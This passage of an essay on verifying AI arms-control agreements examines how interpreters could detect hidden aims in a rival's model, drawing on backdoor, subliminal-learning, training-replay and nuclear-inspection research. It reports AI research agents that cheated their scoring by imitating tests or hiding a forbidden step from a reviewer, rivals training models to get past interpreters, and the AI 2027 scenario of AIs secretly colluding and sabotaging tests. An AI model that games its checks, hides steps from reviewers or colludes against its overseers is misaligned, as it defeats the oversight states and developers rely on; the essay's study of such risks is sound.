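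Each method was scored by how much of the distance between the untreated model and a perfect result it closed. The best methods closed 26 per cent for flattery, 82 per cent for deception and 96 per cent for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. All ten improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a person cost $150.

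These agents always had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where an AI researcher's mistakes can go unnoticed. Finding the aim of an unfamiliar model is more like those problems. Automated attempts to improve interpreters, on the *Pando* task and elsewhere, have so far achieved much less.

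Some agents also cheated even though their work was scored. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which this happened. Some agents built training data that imitated the test, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. A state that used such agents to improve its interpreter could end up with an interpreter that was better only at passing its tests.

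The rival's model improves too, and the rival can automate research on concealment. If it has a copy of the interpreter, its AI agents can keep training the model until the interpreter returns "clean". The rival can easily measure success because it knows the hidden aim and can check that the model still has it, whereas the inspecting state can score its interpreter only on models whose aims it already knows. Automated research may therefore help the rival more than the inspecting state, at least while the rival can train its model against the interpreter.

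*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, an FAS policy memo from about 2025, said that interpretability research lagged behind AI capabilities and cited a projection that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years. That projection predates agents that do research on their own, but the progress that produced those agents also produced more capable target models.

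The inspecting state has one advantage, which is that the submitted file never changes. If the agreement let inspectors keep a sealed copy, they could examine it again a year later with a better interpreter. The rival would then have to hide its model's aim from interpreters that did not exist when it trained the model. This might deter cheating, but a discovery made a year later would be of little use if the rival had already attacked.

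### Whether people could check the report

An interpreter might find the hidden aim and still not report it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the underlying problem. Suppose developers train an AI to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and use it to choose plans whose predicted results look good. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The network may represent the tampering internally, but the predicted images would not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the network to report such information.

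The obvious method is to train the network to answer questions, rewarding answers that people judge correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on the problem, recalls the two kinds of reporter that Christiano and colleagues distinguished. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Applied to an inspection, the two would give these verdicts:

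| Model examined | What it would do | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | Attack | Attack | "Prohibited objective" | "Prohibited objective" |
| Training example | Not attack | Not attack | "Clean" | "Clean" |
| Rival's model | Attack on receiving a secret code | Not attack | "Prohibited objective" | "Clean" |

Both reporters give the right answer whenever people can work it out, so rewards based on those cases cannot favour the translator. They disagree only when people are mistaken, which is when the inspecting state needs the interpreter. If researchers planted the aim themselves, they know the answer and can include examples in training that would fool a judge. But the interpreter must then apply what it learned to a rival's model that someone else built differently.

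*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under several strengths of oversight, telling it which one applies, and then, when the model is used, asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. People who don't know the answer will again find it hard to judge whether the model has the right idea of an ideal evaluator.

Inspectors could try to settle this by reading the interpreter's weights to see which kind of reporter it is. But a capable interpreter is itself a large neural network, so they would need a second interpreter to read it, and perhaps a third to read the second. A more capable interpreter may even widen the legibility gap if its extra capability comes from a larger network. Proposed solutions include having AI systems argue against each other before a judge and relying on mathematical proofs, which so far cover only small models. Inspectors can also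 avoid the problem whenever a finding comes with evidence they can check without trusting the interpreter.

### Why accusing is easier than clearing

An accusation can be supported by evidence that others can check. Under a rule about conduct, a model M is prohibited if M(x) is an attack for at least one input x in X. An interpreter that finds such an input can hand it over for others to rerun, so the demonstration can be valid regardless of who built the interpreter or whether it is honest. A more capable interpreter is useful here because it will find more of these inputs.

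A model M is clean if M(x) is not an attack for any x in X. No single run can establish this, and nobody can yet prove it across every situation for a large language model. The interpreter reports only that it found nothing, and a broken or dishonest interpreter could report the same.

Anyone who holds the secret to one of the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues studied can demonstrate the backdoor by running the network on two inputs, but nobody else can feasibly find it. A defector with the secret could therefore expose in seconds a backdoor that inspectors had missed for years. A builder who had planted no backdoor would have no comparable way to prove its absence.

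A demonstration shows what the model does, but not why its builder made it that way. The inspected state could reply that the attack was an accidental fault. The demonstration would still justify rejecting the model, though perhaps not accusing that state of cheating.

An interpreter may also offer an intervention, a change to the target's activations that triggers an attack. Anyone with white-box access can repeat the change, but it may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and so create the behaviour instead of revealing it. To check this, inspectors could make the same change in models known to be harmless, or look for an ordinary input that has the same effect.

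The two states might agree that every accusation must come with an input that others can rerun, which would make false alarms rare. But if the inspecting state could not find the input that would set off the attack, it would have to accept the model even when its interpreter had found strong signs of a hostile aim.

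## Choosing whose interpreter to use

An accusation comes with evidence that others can rerun, but a verdict of "clean" does not, so its value depends on who built the interpreter and who controlled the machine it ran on. Either state could supply the interpreter, the two could build one together, or they could accept one from a third party.

| Whose interpreter | What the inspecting state must trust | What the inspected state must trust | What they reveal | Main danger |
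|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspecting state's | Its own AI, and the rival's machines if the interpreter runs on them | That the interpreter will not leak secrets or alter the model | The target's weights, to the interpreter; perhaps the interpreter, to the rival | Stolen secrets or an invented accusation |
| The inspected state's | The rival's AI and its operators | Its own AI | Almost nothing | False clearance |
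| A joint one | That the rival's contribution hides nothing | The same | Each side's methods of reading networks | Sabotage by one partner, or a model trained to get past the tool |
| A third party's | The third party's skill, neutrality and security | The same | The target's weights, to the third party | Bias or a leak |

### Sending in one's own interpreter

A state that distrusts its rival will probably want to use its own interpreter, which is consistent with past arms control practice. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used a database of arms control agreements to sort 99 verification arrangements by who did the inspecting. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases (95 per cent). In agreements with more members, they did so in 53 per cent of cases, while bodies created by the treaty inspected in 26 per cent and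 existing outside organisations in 21 per cent.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a two-party case in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest US-Soviet and US-Russian inspection systems had no known major failures.

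The count shows who inspected, not how well they did it or who made their equipment. Baker also notes that inspectors under these treaties mostly made simple measurements. An inspector knows how a tape measure works, but an AI interpreter is also an opaque network, so a state that sends in its own can judge it only by its training data and test results.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, adopts a distinction between confidence and trust drawn by researchers at King's College London. Confidence is a judgement from evidence, while trust is a favourable expectation about someone's motives. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would detect cheating. A government that believes its interpreter mainly because its own engineers built it has trust but little confidence.

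The rival has to let the interpreter into its facility, since it won't want its weights to leave. It would worry that the interpreter might smuggle out secrets in the wording of its report. For the inspecting state, the worry is that the rival might feed the interpreter false activations, or copy the interpreter and train the next model to get past it.

Norwegian inspectors faced a simpler form of this problem in 2010, during an exercise at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. They had to plan how to seal warhead containers and where to use a radiation detector. For security reasons, the British hosts would not explain how the containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fake a reading, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

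### Accepting the rival's interpreter

If the inspected state ran its own interpreter, it would keep its secrets, but its rival would have little reason to believe the result. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, depicts such a case. American diplomats say that China's most advanced AI is probably disloyal to China, and that they can prove it with access to its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer a set of tests, and the Chinese have older models build and run them in Chinese data centres. The results indicate that the AI is loyal, but the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests.

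A footnote to the scenario applies the same reasoning to lie detectors for people. China would not believe a detector built by American AIs, and one built by Chinese AIs might be rigged to make honest Americans look like liars. A government can therefore be wrong to rely on a domestic tool even when its rival has never had access to it, because the government's own AIs may have rigged it.

### What inspectors of nuclear warheads have tried

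States have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. The inspected state, known as the host, cannot simply open the container, because the warhead's design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire such weapons. Inspectors therefore have to use a measuring device that both sides accept. Certification assures the host that the device leaks no secrets, and authentication assures the inspectors that its readings are true. In its account of its research programme, the UK government says both sides must approve each device as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to agreed tasks.

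The usual design includes an information barrier, which receives secret measurements and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. In a 2008 US-British exercise, a physicist from an American weapons laboratory did this job by hand, which required both sides to trust the physicist. From 2007, British and Norwegian specialists developed a device to do the same job. A detector records the gamma rays from a plutonium sample, and the device calculates the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. It reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, because the exact figure may be secret.

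The partners wrote two versions of the software to see which would be easier to authenticate. One uses Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which needs a complex program, called a compiler, to translate it for the machine. The other uses assembly code, which is harder to read but needs much less translation. They tested the device on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples.

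Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help both sides gain confidence. They also found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then protecting it from interference, requires slow and elaborate procedures. Their device measured only one ratio, but after eight years it was still a research tool. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on verifying secret forms of weapons material in a programme called the Trilateral Initiative. They too developed information barriers, but the programme ended without leading to inspections.

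Certification and authentication also conflict. Once the host has certified a device, it won't want inspectors to open it, since they might add a recorder, and inspectors who have authenticated the device won't want the host to keep it overnight. After the device has measured a warhead, the host may refuse to let it leave at all. NNSA (2017), the US nuclear weapons agency, reported that a US-British exercise in 2011 had highlighted this conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* also describes confusion and friction between the two teams over procedure, which arose because the inspectors had not expected to justify their authentication tasks to the host. The two countries were allies with an agreement dating from 1958 to share nuclear secrets, so rivals should expect more trouble.

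Random selection eases the conflict. The host supplies several identical units, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and others to take apart. They can examine the others as closely as they like because those units never go near a warhead. In the 2010 exercise, according to a UK government (2012) presentation, the host would supply and operate the equipment, but it agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

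The protection is easy to calculate. Suppose the host supplies ten units and has tampered with two of them, and the inspectors use one and take apart four of the other nine. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use a tampered unit, a chance of 2/10, and leave the other tampered unit among the five spares that nobody opens, a chance of 5/9:

2/10 × 5/9 = 1/9 ≈ 11 per cent

The host's chance is highest when it tampers with two units, but the inspectors then have a two-in-three chance of opening a tampered one. The calculation assumes that they recognise tampering when they see it.

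### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Inspectors can take a detector apart and compare its circuits with the design and its program with the agreed specification, but an interpreter is a neural network, so they would find only weights and have no design to compare them with. Selecting copies at random doesn't help them check the weights, because every copy has the same ones, and if one copy misreports, they all do. Random selection can still help with the chips and other equipment on which the interpreter runs.

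There is also no agreed measure of a prohibited objective, whereas the ratio of two forms of plutonium has an agreed meaning. Specialists could check the device against samples of known composition, but test models with planted objectives may not resemble a rival's model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the related point that inspectors under AI treaties in general have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present.

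Joint development also has a drawback that it did not have for Britain and Norway. A host that knows exactly how a plutonium detector works might shield the sample or interfere with the reading, but it cannot change the gamma rays that plutonium emits. A state that helped build an interpreter, however, could use its copy to train its next model against it. Sharing the design would therefore help each side both to check the interpreter for sabotage and to defeat it. The partners could reduce this risk by submitting their target models before they finished the interpreter, but they would then have to finish it quickly, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months.

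### A third party, or a model in its place

An international body could supply and run the interpreter instead. Such bodies have mattered most when relations were bad. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies ran only 21 per cent of the arrangements studied but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, but warn that states have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect had a powerful protector.

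A body of this kind would struggle to hire the engineers to build an interpreter. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the rivals were the United States and China, the body might have to start from a model one of them had built, and it would face the same doubts as a joint project.

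*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model itself as the third party, in what it calls a trusted capable model environment. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to show its code. The two agree on a model, a fixed question, what the model may read and what it may output, here only "YES" or "NO". The model reads the code, and the regulator learns only its answer. Two states could set up an inspection in the same way, with the target's weights and activations as the input and "clean" or "prohibited objective" as the output.

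They set three conditions:

1. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, so that nothing can leak later.
2. Fixed rules must control what goes in and out, and all parties must be able to verify that the right model, question and limits are in use.
3. The model must be trustworthy and able to do the task.

To show what would satisfy the first two conditions, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built directly into a chip. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, enclose it in metal to block radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory. Inspectors would treat a radiation detector in much the same way. The third condition is the hardest for rival states to meet. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model for known backdoors, and they acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones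 because they depend on how well the model behaves. They add that making the weights openly available makes checking easier but also lets an attacker search in private for inputs that fool the model.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version. It runs on chips with a trusted execution environment, the protected area in which Scher and Thiergart would run model evaluations. The chip produces a signed statement of which model it ran:

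σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

Hash(weights) is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The nonce is a random number the verifier has just chosen, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The chip signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Similar statements cover the input and the answer. Each side could use these statements to confirm that the agreed interpreter had examined the submitted model and returned the verdict that side received.

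The protected hardware alone did not prevent leaks. Duddu and He gave language models private documents and then used hostile questions to extract sensitive details. One model, Ministral-8B, repeated some of these details every time. After further training to resist such questions, it did so 18 per cent of the time. When a second model also checked each answer and a third rewrote any that leaked, the figure fell to 1 per cent. The rate of indirect leaks, such as paraphrases, fell to 3 per cent, but that evidence is weaker because the judge that counted them was the same kind of model as the checker and could miss the same leaks. An interpreter that gave only a one-word verdict would have fewer ways to leak, but if inspectors wanted its reasons, it would need safeguards like these.

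Duddu and He's design requires every party to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Both companies are American, so China would have to accept the signature of a company under its rival's jurisdiction. The design doesn't cover most side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Duddu and He tested it on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the ones states would most want to inspect. The signature proves which weights ran, but not that the interpreter's verdicts are true, so an interpreter could mislead both states even when every signature is valid.

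### Plans for an AI that everyone trusts

*AI 2027* explores this possibility at a much larger scale. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China make peace by adopting Consensus-1, an AI that their own advanced AIs jointly design.

In the ending where the two countries keep racing, Consensus-1 is supposed to want both nations to flourish, and international monitors watch it replace the older systems. But the AIs that designed it were secretly disloyal to their governments and built it to serve their own aims, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. In the ending where the leading American company slows down, Consensus-1 enforces a peace treaty and runs on new chips that can run nothing else. The peace holds, but China's AI has made a secret deal with the American AI, which reports the deal to the White House. Around 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government.

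In both endings, each country can confirm that the other has installed the agreed system. This monitoring fails to protect them because the governments cannot check what Consensus-1 was built to do, and they left its design to AIs whose aims they cannot check either. The scenario is fiction and gives no estimate of how likely such a betrayal is, but it identifies a risk for a joint interpreter. If two states let their AI systems do most of the design work, they would be relying on those systems not to cooperate against them. Kokotajlo's team recommends neither outcome. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario's sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

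In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has never had a verification system, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that few details were available, including who would run the system. It suggests that an AI could compare states' annual reports with public information, such as scientific papers and purchasing records, and flag discrepancies for human analysts to follow up. Even that would be hard, because 74 of the 113 states that submitted reports kept them restricted. By the convention's working group session in December 2025, only a draft recommendation for a new group on compliance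 and verification had emerged.

An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that states will reject "black box" judgments of their compliance and resist a system controlled by one country or company. It therefore recommends that the AI only raise questions and give its reasons, and that the state have time to reply. If the AI raised a question about a laboratory, analysts could check it by reading the same reports and papers. They could not check an interpreter's verdict that a network is "clean" in this way.

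## Checking that an interpreter has not been tampered with

Inspectors who cannot check a verdict of "clean" can still examine how the interpreter behind it was built and what it ran on. A rival could shape an interpreter at four points:

1. The training data. The rival might supply examples, or answers written by its own models, that teach the interpreter to overlook something.
2. The base model. Engineers usually start from an existing large model, the base, and train it further. Whatever the rival put into the base may survive.
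3. The training run. Someone with access to the machines could use data or code that the partners had not agreed, or swap the finished weights for others.
4. The software and chips that run the interpreter. Even a sound interpreter will mislead its users if the machine feeds it false activations or alters its answer.

Researchers have altered large models with small amounts of planted data, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, cite earlier experiments in which further training on insecure code made models misbehave in general. The base model matters especially for activation oracles, because Karvonen and colleagues made each of theirs from a copy of the model it would read. Inspectors who did the same would be building their interpreter from the rival's model.

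### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless-looking training data can carry a trait from one model to another, so reading the data before using it may not be enough of a precaution. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the version that Nief and colleagues describe, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, although its new training data contained no mention of cats.

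A shared starting point helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that the teacher acquired its trait through training that moved its weights by Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. Gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

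Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, uses this approximation, which holds only while the weights move a little.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. In one of their tests, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

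Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits, after training all the student's weights. It also occurred between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student of an unbiased teacher did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their data in different orders, only 19 per cent of students passed that test. Their median gain was 0.8 points, but one student gained 61. A shared base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its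 finished text. Most of these models were small, and the traits were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

Cleaning the data is an unreliable defence. In *A balloon effect* (2026), correcting one easily measured feature of the teachers' numbers did not detectably reduce transfer, but banning a wider set of features cut it to 26 per cent of its original size. Madl used a teacher that tended to agree with users' false statements, and removed the words that signal agreement or correction from what the students learned. The students still acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

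An interpreter trained on a rival's outputs could therefore pick up a disposition that nobody would notice in the data. The risk is probably greatest if the interpreter and the rival's model share a base model, as they would if a joint project started from one the rival had published. The risk is still hypothetical, because none of these experiments passed on anything as specific as a habit of clearing one country's models. The inspecting state can reduce it by choosing a different base model and producing its own training data, but then it could not build an oracle from a copy of the target.

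### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have long faced a similar problem with compilers, which turn readable source code into binary files that people can hardly read at all. Engineers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an earlier version of the compiler to produce the next one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to exploit this:

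1. He altered the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, the program would also accept a password he knew.
2. He made a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it would insert both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this source and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He removed both alterations from the source.

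Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a tampered compiler whose source code was clean. Anyone who recompiled that source with the installed compiler got a tampered compiler back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An AI interpreter might pass on a hidden flaw in a similar way if engineers used it to write or select the training data for its successor.

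Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a second compiler by different authors. Write c(s, X) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The test has four steps:

1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the process is repeatable, but not that A is honest.
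2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with B to get C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A are different files because T translates source code differently from the compiler that produced A. But if s is the source of A, B and A do the same job, so they must produce the same file when they compile the same source. C is then identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, C will lack them, because A took no part in making B or C, and comparing C with A will reveal the difference.

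The test requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. T may have flaws, and may even have been tampered with, as long as it contains no hidden alteration that affects this particular source. Wheeler ran the test on tcc, a small compiler. He points out that a match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. The source may contain malicious code, but people can look for it by reading the source.

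### What carries over to interpreters

The two states could use Wheeler's method on the compilers and other ordinary programs that train and run an interpreter, but it does not work on the interpreter's weights. To apply it there, inspectors would treat the training data and training code as the source and the weights as the binary, and rebuild the interpreter from a base the rival had never touched. Wheeler's second compilation removes the differences between compilers only because both follow the same programming language definition, and there is no such definition of what an interpreter must report about every possible network.

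An interpreter trained from a different base will have different weights, however long it is trained. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that even two runs of the same training procedure arrive at different, equally valid weights if they start from different random points. Inspectors can therefore only compare how the two interpreters behave. A disagreement about a test model may only mean that one interpreter is less skilled, and interpreters that agree about a thousand test models may still disagree about the next. By contrast, two identical compiler files will behave identically on every input if they run on the same machine.

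### Replaying the training run

Inspectors can get an exact match if they repeat the original training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. Harack and colleagues call the full record of a training run a "training transcript", and they use "proof of training" to mean evidence that the recorded run produced a given model.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round their results. In arithmetic with three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run whose designers fixed the order of every operation so that an auditor can reproduce them all exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports an exact replay of all 2,100 steps tested in further training of models with 7 to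 14 billion weights. The auditor may not need the same kind of chip, since in *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary processor to reproduce the matrix multiplications of several generations of Nvidia chips without any loss of precision.

A full replay costs as much computing as the original training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a cheaper method, in which the builder saves the weights at regular intervals and the verifier re-runs only some of the segments in between. If the builder falsified m of n segments and the verifier replays r at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

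1 − C(n − m, r) / C(n, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Replaying 50 segments out of 1,000 costs about 5 per cent of the training. It would catch 40 false segments about 88 per cent of the time, but a single false one only 5 per cent of the time.

Replaying the training can show that the record of it is false, but it won't reveal harmful examples that the rival has slipped into the agreed data, because an exact replay reproduces the harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code designed to fool partial replay as an open research problem. Replaying only the further training also leaves the base model unchecked. Replaying the base model's own training could cost as much as building a leading model, and its builder would have to disclose the data and methods.

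### Proving which data went in

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for efficient ways to confirm what data a model was trained on. During training, a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. In one of their methods, a verifier with the saved weights looks for this effect to judge whether a particular example was in the data.

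The builder also had to commit in advance to the random seed, a number from which the training program generates its random choices. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar rule for starting weights, which inspectors could compare with a source of randomness that both sides can verify. Otherwise a builder could start from weights it had already doctored and claim they were random.

In experiments, Choi and colleagues' methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from research on an earlier kind of proof, but a state might invent new ones. Showing that an example was in the training data is also easier than showing that nothing else was, and a few planted examples may be enough to tamper with an interpreter. Even a complete and accurate list of the data would not reveal a trait passed to the interpreter through lists of numbers.

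Inspectors would also need to check the training code, because Harack and colleagues warn that it could hide some of a model's abilities behind a password. They add that this code may be the most sensitive thing a state has to declare.

### Freezing the interpreter before the target is known

A state can commit to an interpreter by publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of its weights, which does not reveal the weights. Before either state hands anything over, the inspecting state can publish the hash of its interpreter and the inspected state can publish the hash of its target model. Neither state can then adapt its model to fit the other's, unless it had already stolen the other's model.

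Wheeler recommends a similar precaution, which he calls diversity in time, for compilers. A compiler written long before the suspect one is unlikely to contain hidden code that recognises it. The old copy must be genuine, so he advises taking it from protected original media and checking it with more than one kind of hash.

Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, but the states then have to use an interpreter that may be out of date. If they keep a copy of the target and examine it a year later with a better interpreter, they lose the protection of the hash, because the builders of the new interpreter may already know the target.

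Freezing the interpreter is also a weak defence against a rival that helped to build it. The rival could train the interpreter in advance to return "clean" whenever a certain pattern appears, and later train a target to produce that pattern. To stop either state from training its next model against its own copy of the interpreter, the states could adapt a proposal by Harack and colleagues for locking data with two encryption keys, one from each state, so that neither can open it alone. This would work only if nobody had copied the interpreter before the states locked it.

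### Inspecting the machines together

All these checks depend on the machines that run them. Harack and colleagues argue that the two sides usually have to verify a digital system from the ground up, including the building, the network equipment, the processors and their memory, the operating system and the programs. Both sides would review the code and confirm that the equipment matched the agreed design. They would then use tamper-evident cases, cameras and other sensors to detect later changes. Harack and colleagues also suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

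Chips are the hardest part to check. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip, or prove that two chips are identical. Inspecting a random selection of chips helps only if cheating requires altering many of them. Inspectors can reliably image older, simpler chips, but these are slower. If the rivals designed and made advanced chips together, they could expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

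Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more computing power would take one to three years. They say that no civilian AI data centre was believed, at the time of writing, to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round checks built into or attached to chips until research advances. They also propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. How well these work would depend on how many people knew about the tampering and how loyal they were.

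The inspected state also has reason to check the interpreter, because the inspecting state could build in questions that might reveal a weakness in the inspected state's forces. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. But if the inspecting state disclosed every question to prove that it had included none of this kind, the inspected state could train its model to pass.

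Using several checks helps if they fail independently. A cheat with a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another then has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both (0.2 × 0.05). But if inspectors replay the training on the same suspect chips, one hidden alteration could defeat both the replay and the hardware inspection. They would do better to run the replay on separate machines, which *Hawkeye* could make easier.

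### An aim that nobody planted

If an interpreter passes every check, the two states have strong evidence that the agreed data, code and base model produced its weights, and that those weights produced the verdict. The interpreter could still have an aim that neither state intended. Similarly, *OPEN-1B* acknowledges that a complete audit of training does not remove a model's biases.

Programmers can look for malicious code in a compiler by reading its source, but nobody can reliably work out an interpreter's aims from its training data and code. Even if honest engineers trained the interpreter and inspectors replayed every training step, the record would not show whether it reported only what people would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call such an interpreter a human simulator. To find out whether they had one, inspectors would have to test it on models that would fool people but whose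 aims the inspectors already knew.

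## Testing an interpreter on models with planted objectives

Inspectors can estimate how often an interpreter errs by running it on models whose aims somebody already knows. For this purpose researchers build planted-objective models, which they deliberately train to have a known hidden objective (they usually call them "model organisms"). A test has five steps:

1. The two states agree which objectives are prohibited, for example disabling the other side's radar or missile warning.
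2. Builders train some models to have a prohibited objective, and train others that are as similar as possible but have none.
3. The builders record which is which and hide the answers from everyone who runs the interpreter.
4. The interpreter examines each model separately and returns "prohibited objective" or "clean".
5. The builders reveal the answers, and both states count the errors.

The false-clearance rate is the share of planted-objective models that the interpreter labels as clean. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

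The blind form of this test comes from a 2025 auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored it and to conceal that aim, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One model is too few to give an error rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models.

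### Planting an objective and hiding it

Builders can plant an objective by training a model on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues told a version of Claude to play PRISM-4, a fictional chat model with some odd behaviour, and recorded its conversations. They then trained the target, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, which kept its behaviour otherwise normal.

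The other method is to train the model on documents that describe the behaviour. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed that behaviour. The target model trained on these documents and later received a standing instruction that it was PRISM-4. It then behaved as the documents described, although it had never seen a demonstration.

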